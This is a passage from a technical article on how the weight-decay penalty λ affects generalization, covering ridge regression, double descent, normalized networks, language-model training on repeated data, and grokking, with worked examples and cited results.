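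Rescaling every input to unit variance, which is standard practice for ridge regression, would fix this example. Both coefficients become 1, and λ = 1 gives the optimal error of 1.0. Rescaling doesn't fix the problem in general, because correlated inputs still vary much more along some directions than others.

### Two minima in trained networks

Yilmaz and Heckel then looked for the same pattern in neural networks trained with a squared penalty. They started by training a two-layer ReLU network to convergence at each λ, on data from a linear model whose feature variances shrink by a constant factor from one feature to the next. The test error fell, rose and fell again as λ decreased. Using a larger λ for the second layer than for the first removed the double descent and lowered the best error. The right ratio of penalties has to be tuned for a network, whereas for ridge regression it follows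 from the formula.

They also trained image classifiers:

- A five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong, had a clear minimum at small λ, in the range that practitioners normally use. It reached similar test error at a much larger λ, with worse results in between.
- ResNet-18 on the same noisy data had lower error at every λ, but its curve also had two dips of similar depth.
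- The five-layer network on CIFAR-100, without added label noise, showed a weaker double descent.

The CIFAR-100 result matters most for practice because it was obtained without deliberately adding wrong labels, which few people do. It is also the weakest of the results, so a second minimum in λ may matter little on clean data. The bowl that Lourie and colleagues found for their ResNet18 doesn't conflict with these results, because it covers only the region around the best settings.

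Whether test error has two minima also depends on the regularizer. When Yilmaz and Heckel varied dropout instead of λ, using the same five-layer network and noisy labels, test error followed a single U-shaped curve with its minimum at a dropout rate of 0.4.

The ridge formula suggests why networks behave this way but doesn't prove it. The earlier linear approximation for very wide networks doesn't help, because Yilmaz and Heckel found double descent only at values of λ where the weights move too far for the approximation to hold. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero, even along the many directions that don't affect the network's fit to the training data.

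### Early stopping compared with a penalty

Double descent can also occur as training continues. The share of a feature that gradient descent has fitted after t steps, given earlier, is here 1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ, and it replaces pᵢ in the error formula. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and the two features above, the excess error is 1.5 after 7 steps, almost 2 after 100 steps and 1.5 again after about 69,000 steps. Someone who stopped training when validation error first rose would miss the second dip.

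Stopping after t steps is equivalent to ridge regression only if each feature has its own penalty:

λᵢ = sᵢ²/(1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ) − sᵢ²

The equivalent penalty is close to 1/(ηt), the rule of thumb given earlier, for a feature that the model has barely begun to fit, and far smaller for one that it has almost completely fitted. After 100 steps in the example, it is about 0.1 for the small-scale feature and 0.00003 for the large-scale one. No single λ reproduces both penalties, so early stopping and ridge regression generally give different error curves.

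The difference is larger in networks. The two-layer network had double descent in λ, but when Yilmaz and Heckel trained it without a penalty, its error had no second descent over training time. The five-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10 had double descent in both λ and training time, but the curves had different shapes. It reached about the same best error at two very different values of λ, whereas early stopping had only one best period. One likely reason is that a penalty shrinks the weights even along directions that the training data don't constrain, while early stopping leaves the weights unchanged along those directions.

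Because the two methods act differently, combining them can help. For the five-layer network, stopping early at each λ removed the double descent in λ, and training with a well-chosen λ removed the double descent over training time. In both cases the best error was lower than with either method alone. By contrast, in Rice and colleagues' adversarial training results, adding a weight penalty to early stopping hardly helped.

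### Tuned regularization and double descent in size

In the better-known form of double descent, which occurs as model size grows, test error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit its training data. A similar peak can occur as the number of training examples grows, so more data can make a model of fixed size worse.

In linear regression, the peak comes from dividing by small numbers. When there are about as many weights as examples, some singular values γ of the data matrix are close to zero. Least squares multiplies the noise along each direction by 1/γ, which can be very large. Ridge regression multiplies the noise by γ/(γ² + λ) instead, which is never more than 1/(2√λ).

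Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that a well-chosen λ removes the peak entirely for one class of problems. The inputs are normally distributed and isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². For d inputs and a true weight vector β, the slope of the expected test error in λ is a positive quantity multiplied by

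‖β‖²λ/d − σ²

This expression changes sign exactly once, at λ = dσ²/‖β‖², so for isotropic data the single-minimum claim is proven for the average over training sets. Here λ multiplies the penalty and is not divided by the number of examples. In their example with 500 inputs, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, the best λ is 125 regardless of the number of examples.

At that λ, the expected error is

σ² + σ² E[Σ 1/(γᵢ² + λ)]

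Adding an example never lowers any of the singular values γᵢ, so every term in the sum stays the same or shrinks, and more data never raises the expected error. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a similar result for model size, using models trained only on a random projection of the inputs. With the best λ for each size, a model with a larger projection never has a higher expected error than one with a smaller projection.

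The result extended further in experiments. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, without added label noise, for a million steps each. Test error peaked at intermediate widths with little or no weight decay, but was "largely monotonic" when each width had its best weight decay. They found the same pattern as the number of training images grew for linear classifiers using 500 random ReLU features, trained on pictures of clothing.

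These results are the best support for the hope that a larger model or more data will not make overfitting worse if λ is chosen well each time. However, no single weight decay was best for all the network widths, so a value copied from a smaller model may not be enough. The result also assumes the best λ overall, which a search can miss if there are two minima, as Yilmaz and Heckel found with the same kind of network on the same dataset.

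The theorem's conclusion also fails for some data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two inputs, only one of which is active at a time. With probability 98%, the first input is active and the label is 1. Otherwise, the second is active and the label is randomly +20 or −20. With the best λ, the expected error is below 8.157 for one training example but above 8.179 for two. A second example makes the training set more likely to include the noisy second input, which needs strong regularization, whereas the clean first input needs weak regularization. The error increases by only about 0.3%, so the counterexample is more important in theory than in practice.

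They conjectured that tuned ridge regression still never gets worse with more data when the inputs are normally distributed but vary more in some directions than in others. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, a later theoretical study from 2024, supports a version of this conjecture. Its results for high-dimensional ridge regression imply such monotonicity "in a certain sense".

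Regularization can also cause double descent in model size if λ follows the wrong rule. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, studied deep networks with a path penalty, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Yu's error guarantees for smaller networks require λ to increase with width. Under this rule, test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider, but the rise comes from too much shrinkage, not from fitting noise. Yu also proves that no single λ for all widths can keep these guarantees near the peak and still reach the low error of very wide networks. This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who choose λ to minimize test error, because Yu chooses it to make a proof work. Yu doesn't claim that shrinkage explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty.

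### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Sometimes test error has no minimum at any positive λ. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found this when they used the activity of 3,116 genes to predict ten clinical measurements in 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data for testing) gave a clear best λ above zero, and smaller values led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest λ they tried was best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, error was lowest at a moderate λ but almost as low near λ = 0.

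This is surprising because a linear model with 3,116 weights can fit 64 examples perfectly, including their noise. The explanation is that the data already contain a form of penalty. Suppose one adds q columns of random numbers with variance λ/q to the data matrix X and takes the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Predictions then depend on XXᵀ plus the contribution of the random columns, which approaches λI for large q. Kobak and colleagues prove that the result converges to ridge regression with strength λ. In real data, thousands of low-variance directions can act like the random columns, provided that the few high-variance directions carry most of the information about the label.

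If the data supply more shrinkage than the problem needs, the best explicit penalty is negative. For a model with d relevant inputs, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best λ as dσ²/‖β‖², as in the isotropic case, minus the shrinkage that the irrelevant inputs already provide.

In a simulation with 64 examples and weakly correlated predictors, Kobak and colleagues found that the best λ became negative at about 600 predictors and was −150 at 1,000. By a rough calculation, 1,000 such predictors provide shrinkage of about 1,000 by themselves, so the negative penalty removes only part of that shrinkage. For handwritten digits, with 64 training images and 2,000 random features, the best λ was about −80. But negative penalties are risky, because the error becomes infinite when −λ equals the smallest squared singular value of the data matrix. To get the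 figure of −80, they had to leave out the 20 of their 100 training sets in which that value was below 100.

In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) later derived when the effect occurs in very large linear problems, and gave an example of a two-layer network that also benefits from zero or negative regularization. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) proposes negative regularization as a correction for excessive shrinkage. Kobak and colleagues caution that their results don't explain deep networks.

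These cases show that large models don't always need regularization to predict well. At λ = 0 the model fits its training data perfectly, and any positive λ that narrows the gap between training and test error makes its predictions worse. A large λ still removes the gap, so the existence claim holds.

### Can a search find the best λ?

People choose λ by its error on held-back data, so the number of minima in that estimate matters as well. Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues (2021), in *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?*, studied leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example with a model trained on all the others. They found several minima in two real datasets, even after rescaling every input to unit variance:

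- For 2,938 records of life expectancy with 20 inputs, the curve had no false minima. But when they kept only the directions of highest variance, a common way to reduce noise, false minima appeared for many choices of how many directions to keep.
- For data on the quality of red wines, with 11 chemical measurements, subsets often had several minima. On one subset of 50 wines, two minima differed substantially in both λ and error.

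With only 50 wines, cross-validation is a noisy estimate, so the second minimum in the wine data may not exist in the true test error. Noise is less likely to explain the life-expectancy data. Stephenson and colleagues also proved that a large dataset has no false minima if it varies almost equally in all directions, the linear model fits well enough, and no small group of examples dominates. This is consistent with the isotropic theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues.

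False minima may rarely do much harm. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) proposed a method that searches for the best λ by repeatedly updating an estimate, and checked how often it ended at the wrong minimum. On simulated data with 20 to 500 examples and many different true coefficient vectors, it occasionally returned a λ far from the best one, but the resulting error was never more than 0.01% higher than the lowest possible. This is reassuring for typical problems, but it may not apply to data in which small-scale features have large coefficients.

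In such data, choosing the wrong minimum can greatly increase the error. Suppose the two-feature problem has ten times as many examples, so that v = 0.1. The best λ is then near 0.00001, with an excess error of 0.19. Another minimum, near λ = 0.08, has an excess error of 1.09 and is so shallow that the curve looks flat around it. A search that starts at a large λ and stops at the first minimum would end there, with almost six times the excess error of the best λ.

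When the error dips at more than one value of λ, a search needs a wide range more than it needs small steps. In the original example with v = 1, each dip keeps at least half its depth over a 34-fold range of λ, so a sweep in steps of ten can't miss a dip within its range. It can easily miss one outside, since the two dips are a factor of 10,000 apart. Deep linear networks have the opposite problem, because the only useful values of λ could lie in a window 7% wide. A sensible search therefore starts with widely spaced values over many orders of magnitude, includes λ = 0, and continues past the first rise in error before refining around the best value. The rule that Kim and colleagues used for language models, which stops when no single step up or down helps, is safer when repeated from both a small and a large starting value.

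### One λ for many classes

Even if average test error has a single minimum, the λ that achieves it may suit some kinds of examples and not others. The two-feature example hints at this. Its two minima have the same total error, but at λ = 1 the model has learned nothing useful about the small-scale feature, and at λ = 0.0001 noise has cancelled the benefit of the large-scale one.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured such differences between the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 on randomly cropped images, varied the minimum crop size from the whole image down to 8% of it, and averaged the results over 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes. Accuracy on "academic gown" fell steadily from 62% to 40%, and random cropping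 reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

Cropping hurts some classes more than others because it can remove the part of an image that identifies its class. Weight decay doesn't depend on the content of the images, yet when Balestriero and colleagues varied its strength, λ, accuracy still rose for some classes and fell for others. In statistical tests at 95% confidence, weight decay did not improve accuracy for 30% of classes with ResNet-50, 17% with DenseNet-121 and 79% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Random cropping failed to help only 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50. The weight decay figures can include classes whose accuracy didn't change, so they don't show how many classes it made worse.

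The effect can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained ResNet-50 networks and fitted a new output layer to classify 10,000 species of plants and animals. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used random crops. Someone who downloads the network with the best average accuracy could therefore get one that does poorly on the species they care about.

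Researchers have since worked on this problem for data augmentation. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, report that tuning augmentation for the best average accuracy can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method that narrows the differences between classes. Weight decay is harder than augmentation to adjust for each class, because the classes share most of a network's weights and a separate λ for each one has no obvious meaning. A practitioner can still check validation accuracy class by class before choosing a single λ, and give more weight to the classes where mistakes do the most harm.

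## What does weight decay control in normalized networks and language models?

In ridge regression and in deep networks without normalization, shrinking the weights changes the function the model computes, so a penalty on the weights restricts what the model can learn. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the effect of the size of the weights that feed into them. Weight decay still improves these networks, but mostly by changing how training proceeds.

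### Why the penalty rules out no function

For each neuron, batch normalization takes the weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, one for each example in a batch. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a trainable scale and adds a trainable shift. Suppose the sums for three examples are 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so subtracting and dividing gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If the neuron's weights all shrink to a tenth of their size, the sums become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean and standard deviation also shrink to a tenth, so the results are the same.

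A training loss L with this property is scale-invariant, meaning that L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this implies for weight decay. With the penalty included, the loss at cw is

L(cw) + λ‖cw‖² = L(w) + λc²‖w‖²

As c approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and only L(w) remains. The penalized loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss but never below it, so its lower limit is the same for every λ.

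A network that has memorized random labels can keep doing so with weights so small that the penalty is negligible, whether λ is 0.001 or 1,000. The earlier bound on the penalty, f(0)/λ, still limits the weights but no longer limits the function. So for scale-invariant weights, Martin and Mahoney's first reason for the hope, the optimization view, fails completely. (Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance breaks down for extremely small weights.)

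### Parameters that keep their scale

Real networks are only partly scale-invariant. In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) had to fix the scales and shifts of the normalization layers at 1 and 0 and freeze the last layer at its random starting weights to make an image classifier fully invariant. In an ordinary classifier these parameters are trainable, and a penalty on the last layer restricts the function the network can compute, because small output weights push all classes toward equal probability.

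But this restriction disappears if the penalty leaves out the scales and shifts, as it did in van Laarhoven's experiments. In a plain ReLU network, dividing the last layer's weights by c and multiplying the scales and shifts just before it by c leaves the function unchanged, like the rescaling of a single neuron described earlier. The penalty on the last layer can then also be made arbitrarily small, so even a huge λ doesn't force the best solution toward a null model, though it does if the penalty also covers the scales and shifts. So for normalized networks, even the existence claim depends on which parameters the user exempts from weight decay.

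In the Llama design, which is common for language models, each block normalizes its input and adds its output to a running sum. Multiplying the word embeddings and every block's output weights by the same constant rescales the whole sum, and the next normalization cancels the change. But rescaling the weights that determine how strongly one word attends to another does change the function, so a penalty on them can restrict it. Weight decay in a language model could therefore work in both ways at once.

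### Shorter weights, larger turns

For scale-invariant weights, λ controls how fast the weights change direction. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Differentiating with respect to c shows that the gradient is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem each gradient step makes w longer.

Let G be the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. At other lengths the gradient has length G/‖w‖, and a step with learning rate η turns w by an angle of about

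ηG/‖w‖²

The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. Without weight decay, w keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls toward zero. Weight decay stops the growth. If each step also multiplies w by 1 − ηλ (the usual convention in software, which absorbs the factor of 2 used earlier), the squared length r changes at each step to approximately

(1 − 2ηλ)r + η²G²/r

The shrinking and the growth balance when r = G√(η/(2λ)). Each step then turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians, whatever the size of G. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, typical values for an image classifier, the turn is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. Raising λ by 10% makes it about 5% larger. (Van Laarhoven prints √(η/λ) for the equilibrium rate, but the paper's own formula for the length of the weights gives √(ηλ).)

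Only the product ηλ appears in this result, so doubling λ should have the same effect as doubling η. Van Laarhoven checked this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, and test error hardly changed when η and λ varied but their product stayed constant. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at high values where the decay made up a large part of each step.

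*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the benefit comes from the effective learning rate. (This is not the group that ran the random-label experiments.) The table shows some of the paper's test accuracies, in percent, for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

| Network and data | Batch normalization | Data augmentation | No weight decay | Weight decay |
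|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | no | no | 85.47 | 86.63 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | yes | no | 86.13 | 90.65 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | yes | yes | 92.95 | 95.14 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | yes | yes | 73.61 | 77.73 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | no | no | 83.20 | 84.87 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | yes | no | 86.99 | 88.85 |

Without augmentation, weight decay improved ResNet32 by about one point when the network had no normalization and by 4.5 points when it did. If the penalty worked by excluding complicated functions, we would expect the larger gain without normalization.

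They then applied weight decay to different layers separately. Decay on the last layer, the only one without normalization, made hardly any difference, while decay on the normalized layers produced most of the improvement. In the most direct test, they trained a network without weight decay but rescaled each layer's weights after every epoch to match their length in a second network trained with decay. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the predictions, and it removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between the two networks.

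A higher effective learning rate makes training noisier, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the better generalization to this noise. In Martin and Mahoney's terms, λ then acts as a temperature. Yang and colleagues found similar phase maps for batch size, learning rate and weight decay, which is consistent with this interpretation.

### Boundaries in the effective learning rate

If λ works through the effective learning rate, the smoothness claim depends on how training responds to that rate. Kodryan and colleagues trained image classifiers at many effective learning rates, keeping each rate fixed by holding the total length of the weights constant. They found three regimes. At low rates, the training loss converged to a minimum. At intermediate rates, it kept fluctuating around a level well above the minimum but below that of random guessing. At high rates, training diverged and resembled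 a random walk.

Their simplest example shows what the first boundary can look like. The function αx²/(x² + y²) depends only on the direction of (x, y) and has a minimum of zero. Gradient descent reaches zero if the effective learning rate η is below 1/α. Above that, the function settles at (α − 1/η)/2. For α = 1, this is 0.005 at a rate of 1.01 and 0.045 at a rate of 1.1, so the final value has a kink at the boundary but no jump. With a sum of three such terms, where α is 1, 2 and 4, gradient descent can converge only below a rate of 1/7, because the terms share one overall rate. Runs at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 showed the three regimes in turn.

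So a large enough λ can still prevent overfitting in a normalized network, by making training too unsteady to fit the data. The effect is harder to see in ordinary training because practitioners lower the learning rate toward the end, which lets the network converge. Kodryan and colleagues found that within the first regime, different rates led to recognizably different minima, and higher rates generally led to better ones. The choice of λ can therefore matter even when every network fits its training data.

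Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found another boundary, this time as λ changed. They measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In practice, the sharpness of a neural network tends to rise to about this value and hover there. They trained a small fully connected network with η = 0.02, which makes 2/η equal to 100. By standard reasoning, weight decay of 0.02 should lower this value to 99.98. The sharpness instead settled near 80, and results were consistent across six random starts.

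Below a critical λ, the final sharpness hardly changed, and above it, sharpness fell further as λ increased. This pattern fits a kink better than a jump. In convolutional networks, weight decay only damped the fluctuations. Saether and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but they report that going past the critical λ did not harm test loss. They used only 5,000 training images and computed each step from all of them, so larger networks trained on small batches may behave differently.

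### Removing weight decay partway through training

If weight decay acts on the course of training, its timing should matter. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Test error was about 5% when they used weight decay throughout, and still about 5% when they switched it off after 100 epochs. When they started weight decay only after the first 50 epochs, test error was about 7%.

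In a convex problem, only the final λ would matter, because training would reach the same minimum. Here, networks that finish with the same λ can have test errors of 5% or 7%. Since they fit the training data almost perfectly, their generalization gaps also differ by about two percentage points. The gap therefore depends on more than λ, much as it does in the networks with hysteresis.

Golatkar and colleagues also applied weight decay during a single window of 50 epochs. Compared with no weight decay, accuracy rose by 1.92 points when the window began at epoch 0, by 1.39 points when it began at epoch 25, and by only 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50. They conclude that training has an early critical period, in which regularization steers the network toward a region with many good solutions. After this period, changing the penalty still changes the weights but not the test accuracy.

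The learning-rate schedule may explain part of this more simply. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, and in these experiments η fell by 3% per epoch. The three windows therefore contained about 78%, 37% and 17% of the total learning rate, so weight decay had far less influence in the later ones. A constant learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations. Golatkar and colleagues tried one, but the result was inconclusive because test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules.

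Their results also limit how much the effective learning rate can explain. Removing batch normalization left the pattern largely unchanged, so weight decay must help early in training even when the weights aren't scale-invariant. With their schedule, a high effective learning rate helped mainly when it came early.

### Language models that read their data once

Developers have usually trained large language models on each piece of text only once or a few times. During a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so there is little overfitting for weight decay to prevent. Saether and colleagues cite *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, by Francesco D'Angelo, Maksym Andriushchenko and others, for the view that weight decay now mainly stabilizes training.

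Stronger weight decay can even be harmful in single-pass training, where Lovelace and colleagues found that λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than the customary 0.1 at every compute budget they tested.

One useful way to think about λ here is as the length of a model's memory. Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient update. An update made k steps ago has since shrunk by a factor of about exp(−ηλk). After 1/(ηλ) steps, 37% of it remains. Training on D tokens in batches of B tokens takes D/B steps, so as a share of the whole run the memory lasts

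B/(ηλD)

Earlier work suggested keeping this share constant across training runs. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) confirmed one consequence, that the best λ is proportional to the batch size when model size and data stay fixed. But they found that the best share changes as model and data grow, following a precise power law in the number of tokens per parameter, which lets them predict a good λ before a large run begins. This suggests that the best λ varies in an orderly way with scale, although the law concerns the final loss and not the generalization gap.

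### Training repeatedly on limited text

Overfitting returns when a model is trained on the same text many times. Kim and colleagues found that with the usual weight decay, a 300-million-parameter model's training loss kept falling as they increased the number of passes, but its validation loss eventually rose. The table gives the best settings from their tuning runs on 200 million tokens, described earlier. I calculated 1/(ηλ) in the last column using each run's highest learning rate and their batch size of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

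| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the data | λ | Memory, in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.41 |

In every case the memory is shorter than one pass, so most of an update's contribution has faded before the model sees the same text again. With λ fixed at 0.1, the best 300-million-parameter run used a learning rate of 0.001 and eight passes. Its memory was about 13 passes, longer than the whole run, so each pass could reinforce accidental patterns learned in earlier ones. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their loss curves. Under strong decay, both training and validation loss fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end, when the falling learning rate lengthens the memory.

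With tuned settings, the validation loss closely followed

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio usually recommended for efficient use of compute, and it was still better than the smaller ones. Kim and colleagues estimate the best achievable loss as 3.43 with tuned weight decay and 3.75 without it. By their calculation, the usual recipe would need 2.3 times as much data to match the tuned one.

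This is the strongest recent evidence that regularization can prevent overfitting in large networks. At each model size, some λ stopped the overfitting, and the models still learned more than they did with weaker decay. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' results on tuned regularization in much smaller models. But λ has to change with model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's λ of 0.8 for larger models too, loss no longer fell steadily with size. Across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the best λ rose with model size and fell with the amount of data, and it stayed near 0.8 when the two grew in proportion.

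The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. The curve has three constants fitted to only four model sizes, and repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the estimated limit by up to 0.02. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had fewer layers than the 600-million-parameter one, which may have made it look worse at low λ. Kim and colleagues saw no sign of a second minimum in early experiments, though they changed λ only by factors of two.

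Two other papers bear more directly on smoothness. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the difference between validation and training loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. Lovelace and colleagues extended their comparison of λ = 0.1 and 1.0 to include 0.5 and 3.0, and found that the coefficient measuring the harm from repeating data fell smoothly across all four values. There could still be a jump between such widely spaced values, but these results make a sudden drop between 0.1 and 1.0 less likely.

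Strong weight decay raises the loss when a model sees its data only once, so it helps only when the model repeats the data enough times. For 250 million tokens of text, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that λ = 1.0 would begin to outperform the usual 0.1 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They tested this by training models, using their formula to choose the model size and number of passes for each λ. Near the predicted point, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 22.9 with λ = 1.0 and 23.4 with λ = 0.1. With about three times as much compute, it fell to 20.3 with λ = 1.0 but only to 23.1 with λ = 0.1.

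### When other regularizers join in

Too little weight decay can distort comparisons between methods. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words, seemed to resist overfitting on repeated text better than ordinary models, which predict the next word. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. With λ = 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from using too little weight decay on the ordinary model. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the ordinary model isn't necessarily better.

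Masking still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next word from masked text as well as from the original. The loss fell by about 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. So the best λ doesn't remove every kind of overfitting, even when weight decay alone prevents most of it.

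Combining several models changes the best λ too. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of independently trained 300-million-parameter models, which is called ensembling. The best ensembles used half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging benefited from the differences in what the members had learned. For a very large ensemble, the estimated loss was 3.27 with these settings and 3.34 with the best settings for a single model. A λ that minimizes overfitting in each network can therefore be too high for the ensemble.

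Strong weight decay also seems to help only when training starts from scratch. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, smaller batches and repeated passes improved its accuracy, but weight decay didn't. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found that weight decay had a minimal and noisy effect on fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that decay shrinks all the weights, including those that hold what the model learned from its original data, and a small new dataset can't restore them. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights, like the one Hu and colleagues analysed for noisy labels, would avoid this, but neither paper reports testing one.

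## Why can generalization come late and suddenly at a fixed weight decay?

On some small tasks, a network fits all its training data, does no better than chance on new data for a long time, and then learns the general rule while λ stays fixed. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Stopping early is a mistake on these tasks, although it is the natural response when a language model's validation loss rises after too many passes over the same text with little weight decay.

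### The gap depends on when one measures it

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables such as division modulo 97, where results wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure from examples. Half of the division table's 9,312 entries served as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy stayed close to chance, about 1%, until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at close to a million.

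With λ fixed at zero, the gap between training and validation accuracy was almost 99 points at 1,000 steps and almost zero at a million. (The researchers left out weight decay to emphasize the delay.) A curve of the gap against λ means little unless the length of training is also fixed.

Early stopping helps with noisy labels, but here it would have prevented generalization. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again, so the usual rule of stopping when validation loss rises would have kept a network that was useless on new entries.

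The change is also less sudden than it looks on the usual logarithmic time axis, since accuracy took up to 900,000 steps to rise from chance to nearly perfect. If it rose evenly on the logarithmic axis, training 10% longer would have raised it by about four percentage points.

On a table of permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize within 100,000 steps, compared with most other changes that Power and colleagues tried. The time to generalize also depended on the amount of data. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would make that time five to eight times as long.

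### Maps of learning rate and weight decay

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped the outcome of training at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They sorted the runs into four groups:

| Outcome | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
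| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Their simplest model gives each number a trainable vector, adds the vectors of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. The model generalizes when the vectors form a regular pattern. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8. The decoder then gets 5 + 9 right without training on it. But a decoder that learns quickly can memorize the training answers before the vectors form such a pattern.

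With a fast decoder, increasing weight decay changed the outcome from memorization to grokking, then to comprehension, and finally to confusion. Liu and colleagues therefore regard grokking as a sign of badly tuned settings. In a transformer, some weight decay on the decoder made generalization much faster, and enough dropout removed the delay.

These maps support the useful version of the existence claim, since some settings let the network generalize. They are weaker evidence against the smoothness claim because their boundaries depend on cutoffs. Under the table's definitions, for example, the division example from Power and colleagues counts as memorization because the network had barely begun to generalize after 100,000 steps.

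A limit on training time can create a boundary in λ between networks that generalize and networks that don't. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning two tasks at once generalized after about 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1, after about 28,000 to 45,000 at λ between 0.2 and 0.3, and never at λ = 0. These times are roughly 10,000/λ. If that rule holds more widely, a sweep that stops at 100,000 steps will show a large generalization gap below λ = 0.1 and almost none above it. With a million steps, the boundary would move to λ = 0.01.

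Some maps also assume that the useful values of λ form a single range. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) tried increasing values of λ at each learning rate and, once two in a row gave confusion, counted all larger values as confusion too. It justifies this shortcut by citing earlier findings that loss often has a single minimum in λ. The shortcut saves computation, but the resulting map can't reveal a second range of useful values.

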